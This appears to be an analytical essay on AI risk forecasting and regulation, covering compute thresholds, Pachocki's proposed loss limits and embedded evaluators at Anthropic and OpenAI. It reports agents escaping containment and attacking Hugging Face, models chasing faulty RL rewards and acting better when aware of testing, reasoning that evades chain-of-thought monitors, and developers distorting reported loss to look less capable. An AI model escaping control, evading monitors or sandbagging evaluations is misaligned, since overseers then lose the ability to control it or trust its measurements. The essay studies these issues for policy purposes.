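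Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese group, partly because the attacker used Chinese tools and AI models. It also found Anthropic's Claude Code installed. How much the AI contributed is unclear. The attacker had a custom program unlike the public ones and combined the PHP flaw with a second flaw in Linux, which suggests considerable skill with or without a model.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

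When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the prediction may have been wrong, or people may have believed it and prevented the disaster. The sociologist Robert Merton called the second case a "suicidal prophecy" in 1948. Suppose a forecaster expects criminals to break into 1% of a million vulnerable servers, or 10,000. The owners read the forecast and fix 900,000 servers. Criminals then break into 1% of the remaining 100,000, or 1,000. The forecast was ten times too high, even though the forecaster got the 1% rate right.

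The share of unpatched servers that criminals broke into can show which of the two explanations is right. If it was 1%, the warning was accurate and the defense worked. If it was 0.01%, the forecaster overestimated the criminals, and most of the patched servers would have been safe anyway.

For PHP, the evidence suggests that the fear was exaggerated, at least for the first weeks. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, and the security commentator Sanabria wrote in the second week that none of the public attack programs seemed to work. If attacks had been easy, large numbers of those servers should have been compromised, even if careful owners had patched theirs. The difficulty of the attack therefore probably protected more servers in October than patching did. Patching was still useful because it also protected servers against later attacks. Two security firms apparently had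 working attack programs that they kept private, and Sanabria thought somebody else would eventually reproduce them. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the profession had overreacted, and the answer depends on attacks that may not have happened yet.

A warning reaches attackers too. Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out. This is common because a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. A forecast can therefore prompt attacks as well as defenses, and a forecaster has to guess which side will move faster.

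The wider warnings of 2026 show how misleading an early count can be. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that advanced AI could transform hacking within months rather than years. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had since released fixes at record rates and that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. The warning then seemed either to have worked or to have been a false alarm. Two months later, the NCSC dated the start of the marked rise it reported to September.

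A forecaster can avoid some of this problem by making the prediction conditional. For example, "Criminals will break into about 1% of the servers that still have this flaw a month from now" can be tested no matter how many owners fix their servers. A prediction of the total number of victims depends on both what attackers do and how many owners heed the warning.

### How people learn to use the tools

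Most people who use AI don't want to harm anybody. Their gains and losses depend on how well they judge when the model helps. People can be surprisingly bad at this, and the clearest evidence comes from programmers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR with 16 experienced developers. On average, the developers had worked for five years on the software projects in the trial, which were large and had high standards. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each job to decide whether the developer could use AI. Because the jobs were already listed, developers couldn't choose easier ones to do with AI or without it.

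There were 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When the coin allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked or none, and mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They earned $150 an hour and usually recorded their screens. The researchers then calculated:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The calculation also allowed for the difficulty of each job.

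| Who estimated | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The developers, in advance | −24% |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (range +2% to +39%) |

A job that would have taken two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes with it. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so they could have avoided the slowdown by judging correctly when to use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them time.

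Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. They warn against generalizing to other programmers, other kinds of work or later models. The developers reported their own working times and knew when they were using AI. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and inexperience with it may have contributed, though the trial was too small to provide much evidence about that.

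METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect. The returning developers' estimate still moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up in about a year. Better tools, more practice or a different choice of tasks could each explain the change.

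METR doesn't trust these numbers much, mainly because developers had become used to working with AI. More of them refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so METR thinks the true benefit was larger than the measured one.

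The refusals may be more useful for forecasting than the averages, because they show that reliance can grow within months and that it removes the people who could have served as a comparison. A company whose programmers won't work without AI also has more to lose when a provider withdraws a model or has a long outage, and no test of the model would reveal that harm. Criminals have to learn to use the tools too, and may misjudge them as badly as the developers did. There is therefore some reason to doubt both attackers' early claims about what AI does for them and forecasts that assume they won't get better at using the tools.

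### Companion chatbots

Some people use chatbots for company, and this may make them lonelier. A survey finding that heavy users are lonelier than others wouldn't be enough to show this, because lonely people may have been more likely to start using chatbots.

Experiments can show how using AI companions affects people, at least over short periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. People felt this relief repeatedly over a week of use, but a week is too short to show whether they start to see less of their friends.

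Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, ran a longer experiment in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in one of nine ways for four weeks. People typed or spoke to one of two voices, and discussed personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. Voice seemed slightly better than text for loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but went with less emotional dependence than open-ended ones.

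People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a version of the chatbot but let them decide how much to use it, so this result is only an association. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people better or worse off.

The two studies could mean that a conversation brings relief the same day while heavy use does harm over months, but they could equally well mean that lonely people talk to chatbots more. To tell which is true, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use chatbots, for example by paying some heavy users to stop, and follow them for much longer than four weeks. Meanwhile, developers keep changing how the chatbots behave, as OpenAI did by accident with the flattering version of GPT-4o, so results from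 one version may not apply to the next.

### Whether slow adoption buys time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will have more time to adapt than forecasts of AI capabilities suggest. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and institutions to use those products well. The last stage is slow because organizations have to change their routines and training, and sometimes the law has to change too. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades as well, particularly in areas such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.

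"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter or a bank's security checks may catch the fraud. On this view, making hospitals, banks and software harder to damage matters more than predicting the exact abilities of next year's model.

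The attacks of 2026 are the best argument against counting on slow adoption. Criminals don't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce, and they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. By November, criminals and state-sponsored groups were both using an AI hacking program called Artex, according to an FBI warning that Martin cites, and it had reportedly played a part in a break-in at the European Commission. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because automated defenses aren't mature enough to rely on.

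The argument that slow adoption limits AI risk is incomplete because it leaves out attackers. A hospital that adopts AI slowly has some protection from the mistakes of its own AI, but none from a criminal who started using AI last month. If the same caution makes the hospital slow to replace old software, it becomes an easier target.

Programmers have also adopted AI tools quickly. In February 2026, METR cited a statistic that Claude Code alone wrote about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that programming is unusual, since programmers like new tools and can usually undo a mistake. They could also point to the 2025 trial, in which models with impressive test scores slowed experts down.

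Their case for outside defenses has held up better than their timetable. The NCSC thinks standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and the AI programs are so noisy that they are easy to detect, though later ones may be quieter. Software makers sped up their fixes after the June warning. The mistakes that let developers' own models into real systems during tests that summer were also mostly basic, such as exposed passwords. So defenders know what to do, but it is unclear whether enough of them will do it in time.

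In *Cyber chief*, a statement issued with its annual review, the NCSC warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment in defenses. Such attacks would not by themselves refute Narayanan and Kapoor. It will be more useful to compare the damage they do to organizations that followed the advice with the damage to those that didn't.

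## Which predictions a regulator needs

Government officials choose which models to examine, prepare defenses before models gain dangerous abilities, decide what to do about a finished model, and settle who pays when something goes wrong. Each task requires different knowledge, and none requires forecasting from a training budget how much damage criminals will do.

The European Union's AI Act already covers parts of this work, as does California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models.

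| Task | What officials must know | A rule in force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing models to examine | A rough ranking, early | Compute thresholds: 10^25 operations in the AI Act, 10^26 in SB 53 | AI Act duties since August 2025, SB 53 since January 2026 |
| Preparing defenses | A range of dates for dangerous abilities | SB 53: regular summaries of the risk from models that a company uses internally | In force since January 2026 |
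| Deciding on one finished model | What this model does now | AI Act: developers must test models above the threshold, and the European Commission can order a withdrawal | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| Liability and emergency resources | How often harm happens and what it costs | SB 53: incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force, with the state's first public summary due in January 2027 |

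Errors are much more serious in some of these jobs than in others. If officials examine a harmless model, they waste some expert time. If they approve a dangerous one and the developer then publishes its parameters, nobody can withdraw the model.

### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers can improve a model in ways that add little training compute. Hooker recommended adjusting the thresholds as the field changes and using them alongside other measures of risk.

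In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that governments should use training compute to regulate AI, but only as a first filter because it is a crude measure. Closer tests would then determine which safeguards a model needs. Compute works as a first filter because a developer knows roughly how much a run will use before it starts, outsiders can partly check the figure, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

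Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and five are dangerous. A filter that selects 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones, cuts the examiners' work by 90% and misses one dangerous model, even if it doesn't measure risk. If better training recipes later make small models dangerous, the same filter might select 20 models and include only one of the five. Heim and Koessler therefore have a good answer to the complaint that compute isn't risk, but it holds only if compute ranks models roughly in order of risk.

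More pretraining does not always make a model markedly more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Examining a large model unnecessarily does little harm compared with failing to examine a dangerous small one, and the AI Act allows for both mistakes. A developer above the Act's training-compute threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it, using evidence such as test results and the number of users.

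Caputo argued in 2025 that regulation based on compute works much less well when the gains come after pretraining. Scaling up pretraining took enormous amounts of chips and electricity, which governments could track, and they could use scaling laws to estimate what kind of advance to expect from a run. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by counting the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a model's total. But it leaves out the compute a model uses while answering and the experiments a company runs to find a better training method.

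Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement, disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, adds that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it covers roughly the same training computation as SB 53's threshold. SB 53 requires a developer that has trained any model above the threshold to publish a safety framework, but it requires a report at release only for the models above it. Most of the year's Claude models would therefore not need a report, although Anthropic publishes reports on many of them anyway.

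The statement covers only most of the models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks it is consistent with the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, having used more operations. In Nesov's rough example, Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and recipe improvements that became available in 2026 make each operation worth about three earlier ones. A new model as good as Fable 5 would then need about 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. Another threefold improvement would lower the number needed for the same capability to 3.3 × 10^25, and one more would lower it to 1.1 × 10^25, barely above the EU's threshold.

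This also affects international agreements. backslashN mentions Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public on the theory that governments could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. The cheaper a dangerous model becomes, the more clusters governments would have to monitor.

A lower threshold would help for a while. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has called since June 2026 for large developers' obligations to start at 10^25. A tenfold cut offsets a little over three years of progress if recipes improve twofold a year, or about two years if they improve threefold. A filter that ranks models, for instance by selecting each large developer's strongest ones, wouldn't go out of date in this way. Officials could also monitor companies instead of training runs, since Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even if no single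 run uses much of it. SB 53 already does some of this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### Time to prepare defenses

Replacing old software in hospitals takes years, and so does building up the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Officials who plan such work need to know when a dangerous ability might arrive, but they can use a wide range of dates because the decision turns mainly on the early end:

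start preparing when: earliest plausible arrival ≤ time the defense takes

Suppose a defense takes 18 months to put in place, and forecasters expect AI to gain the ability it guards against between 2 and 21 months from now. That range is precise enough for this decision. Officials should already have started, because the ability could arrive before the defense is ready. Narrowing the range to 10 to 14 months would not change the decision. A range of 24 to 60 months would allow them to wait, provided they check the forecast again every few months. Starting too early costs money, so an early start makes more sense for defenses that are useful in any case, such as fixing old software, than for ones that only one particular attack would justify.

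SB 53 gives officials some of the information they need. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These models can be stronger than any public one. Anthropic's internal model of August 2026 had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which the company had not yet released, so a good summary could have given the state early notice of a model of that quality. Such notice may give the state enough time to warn banks and hospitals, but not give them enough time to replace their software.

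Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. The notice covers how much compute the run will use, so the Commission still has to guess what the model will be able to do.

### One finished model

When a model already exists, officials can test it, and a forecast of its abilities adds little. The main mistake to avoid is testing the wrong thing. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, made this point about agents at a conference in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A weaker model with a better harness, the software around it, can outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may approve something quite different from what customers will use. Solaiman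 also said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require the model's parameters.

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models above its threshold, including by attacking them as an adversary would. The Commission can demand that a model be restricted or withdrawn. This is the right kind of rule because it relies on evidence about the model in question. But Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When a test is inconclusive, an official can still require more safeguards. Whether to do so depends on who should bear the burden of proof, which a better forecast wouldn't settle.

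### Liability and emergency resources

Insurers, courts and emergency planners need to know how often harm occurs and how much it costs. They can estimate both from past incidents if there are enough of them. If people report four independent incidents in a year, the true yearly rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 10. With 80 incidents, the plausible range is about 63 to 100. An insurer can therefore set a sensible price for cover against common frauds within a year or two, but pandemics are too rare to price reliably from incident records.

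SB 53 won't fill this gap quickly. It defines critical safety incidents mainly as extreme cases, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. If a model broke into a company's servers during a test and hurt nobody, the break-in might not qualify, even though such events are the most useful warnings.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing, and that in July hundreds of agents escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face for more than two days. Even if the state proves the count of 80, a regulator would also need to know the number of test runs, because 80 failures in a thousand runs call for a very different response than 80 in a billion.

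Unpredictable abilities also complicate the question of fault. In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether a careful developer could have foreseen the general kind of harm. Developers often can't predict a new model's particular abilities, and might cite this in their defense, but they may still be able to foresee the kind of harm. For example, a company that has read two years of reports about agents breaking out of test environments can foresee another break-out without knowing which model will do it or how.

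### What Pachocki proposes

The proposal at the center of the dispute would add a limit that a developer reaches during pretraining, before it has a finished product. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. His example of such progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second program reads the reasoning that a model writes out and looks for misbehavior. He expects this method to get worse as models improve, and models to become more aware of being tested. He also wants shared standards for evaluating the next models and for attacking the arguments that they are safe, in time for the models' first use. After one limit, developers would agree on the next.

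According to 机器之心, Pachocki chose loss for several reasons. It sums up broad ability in one number, and it still distinguishes between models after benchmarks become too easy. It might give warning of abilities nobody has tested for. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if a model could become dangerous during that stage. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for slowing AI down.

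He concedes four difficulties, which Larsen and colleagues list:

- Companies can't easily compare their losses.
- A loss doesn't correspond to any test result that tells a developer what to do.
- Loss leaves out progress after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible on a given text.

Larsen and colleagues don't think the trouble with comparisons is serious, because a neutral party could write one test text for every company. OpenAI staff told Davidmanheim much the same about differences in tokenizers, and said they weren't yet making a specific proposal. The missing link to test results and the unknown floor make it hard to choose the right limit. Larsen and colleagues respond by arguing that AI development should slow down now, whatever the exact level. The chart doesn't show where danger begins, so it doesn't help anyone who doesn't already believe that.

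Post-training is the most important difficulty with a limit on loss. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then help build even more capable systems under the same limit.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan cites OpenAI models with nearly equal losses but very different scores as evidence that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. His other two objections are about how companies would behave once loss became a limit.

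Developers could game a measure based on training loss. 机器之心 summarizes several ways to report a worse loss without hurting the finished model. A developer could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, use a method that doesn't directly minimize the loss, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Some of these are ordinary research choices, so a company might make them for good reasons and still benefit from the worse reported loss.

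A developer could make a model look less capable by slightly distorting its loss. Suppose the developer leaves one symbol out of the pretraining text, and that symbol makes up 0.5% of the test text. If the loss on those tokens rises from 1 to 15, the average rises by 0.07. A model whose loss would have been 0.70, at the edge of the window that worries Pachocki, would report 0.77 and look slightly worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. Brief extra training could then teach it the symbol. An auditor who looked at the loss for each kind of token would notice this at once. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also read the training code and data, and try to bring out abilities that the company has hidden. They admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, for instance when a company trains a model to predict several tokens at a time.

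Kaplan prefers to set the limit on a capability index because customers pay for the abilities an index measures, not for a low loss. To look weaker on the index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. This is a good argument for public models, but it is weaker for models that a company uses only for its own research, which are the ones most likely to speed up AI development. The company can put little effort into testing such a model, and no customer will see the difference.

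Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward small base models with very intense reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which models earn rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intense training can magnify the mistake and teach the model to chase high scores. Kaplan links some of Anthropic's recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

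He also published scores for misaligned behavior in an automated audit of four models that went through the same round of post-training. Lower is better:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The trend is in the direction Kaplan expects, and he calls the evidence preliminary. One reason is that Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it was being tested. The table also doesn't quite test his claim, because it compares weak and strong base models after similar post-training, whereas a limit on loss would lead to weak base models with much more post-training than usual. To test his claim, Anthropic would have to train one small base model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and audit each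 version.

Researchers have only begun to measure these effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formula for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and notes that most arguments on the subject are still qualitative. Kaplan's objection is also qualitative, though well informed.

Improving the base model also carries a risk, because a better model can do more without writing out its reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became somewhat less legible, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models can improve along with the models they monitor. That would help with reasoning that is hard to follow, but a better monitor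 still can't read steps that the model doesn't write down.

### Progress that piles up behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project conclude that a limit on loss would help but would be worse than other ways of slowing down, mainly because companies would keep finding better recipes during the limit without using them. Somebody could steal the unused recipes, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ends or when it decides to break its promise.

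Suppose OpenAI stops at a loss of 0.73 for six months, then takes three months to train a new model. Without a limit, suppose also that its loss would fall by 0.013 a month, roughly its pace in 2026:

| Months from the start | No limit | Limit, research continues | Limit, research at half speed for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

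If research continues at full speed, by the ninth month the loss is the same as it would have been without the limit. The limit still delays every model in between, which gives defenders some time. But the new model's loss is 0.12 below the old one's, a drop as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and it crosses Pachocki's window in one training run. For abilities that appear suddenly, this is about the worst way to restart, because nobody would have tested any model in between.

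Pachocki's idea of successive limits would help, since a company could be required to train and test a model at 0.70 before it went to 0.67. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining recipes, though that is much harder to check than a number. They point out that nearly every way of slowing down builds up the potential for a later jump. If companies move computing power away from AI research, they can move it back, and if they delay the release of models, stronger ones accumulate inside the company. A later jump makes a limit harmful overall only if it does more damage than the delay prevented, and some limits may last or end gradually. This seems right to me, but the value of the delay depends on what people do with it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that it would be safe to start again.

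### How the limit does on each task

Loss has an advantage over compute for choosing which models to examine, because it already reflects improvements in the training recipe. But officials can estimate a company's compute from its chips and electricity, while they learn the loss only if the company tells them. A filter based on loss alone would also have picked GPT-4.5 for examination before the stronger o3. Loss is therefore more useful as a supplement to an index of finished models than as a replacement for it.

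Training loss can help officials prepare defenses, because a developer knows it at the end of pretraining, before the months of post-training and testing that usually precede a release. A sharp fall could therefore trigger more tests and an early warning to security agencies. The warning would be vague, since even Pachocki doesn't know which abilities to expect in his window, and a hospital can't patch its software without knowing which ability to defend against.

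Training loss is almost useless to an official deciding about one finished model, because post-training, tools and safeguards have changed the model since anyone measured its loss. It is also no use for deciding liability or setting emergency budgets, which depend on what happened and what it cost.

The limit makes most sense as a way to slow development. Companies could agree to stop training at a certain loss without predicting any particular danger, just as a government can set a speed limit without predicting which driver will crash. Someone would still have to check that the companies complied. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki names no adjudicator. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on November 30 that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and they didn't name an outside verifier in their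 essay either.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing similar figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measures relate more directly than loss to the danger both companies say they fear, AI improving itself without human oversight. But only the company can collect them, so their value depends on whether outsiders can check them.

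### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, both companies began to let outsiders check. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories set in advance, and decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

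OpenAI followed in mid-November with embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's study of research at Anthropic shows what this kind of access can add. Anthropic's public report of August described the speed-up that AI brought to its own research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested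 that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both wordings fit that number, but a reader of the public version would have thought the speed-up was safely below twofold, and only someone who had seen the private report could correct that.

The same study shows the limits of METR's access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic redacted heavily, saying this protected information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't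 discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of it.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but bank examiners have more authority. They have a legal right to be there, and their agency can order a bank to change. METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, and it can publish a warning but can't stop a training run. Both companies' arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

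Evaluations can also be too slow. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published its findings a week later. Between August and November, the score of Anthropic's best internal model on the company's capability index rose from 175.8 to 186.3. That rise is about half the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's public version of the index. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. An evaluator who needs eleven weeks can't finish in that time, so the checks would have to run continuously, with tests written and access arranged before the model exists.
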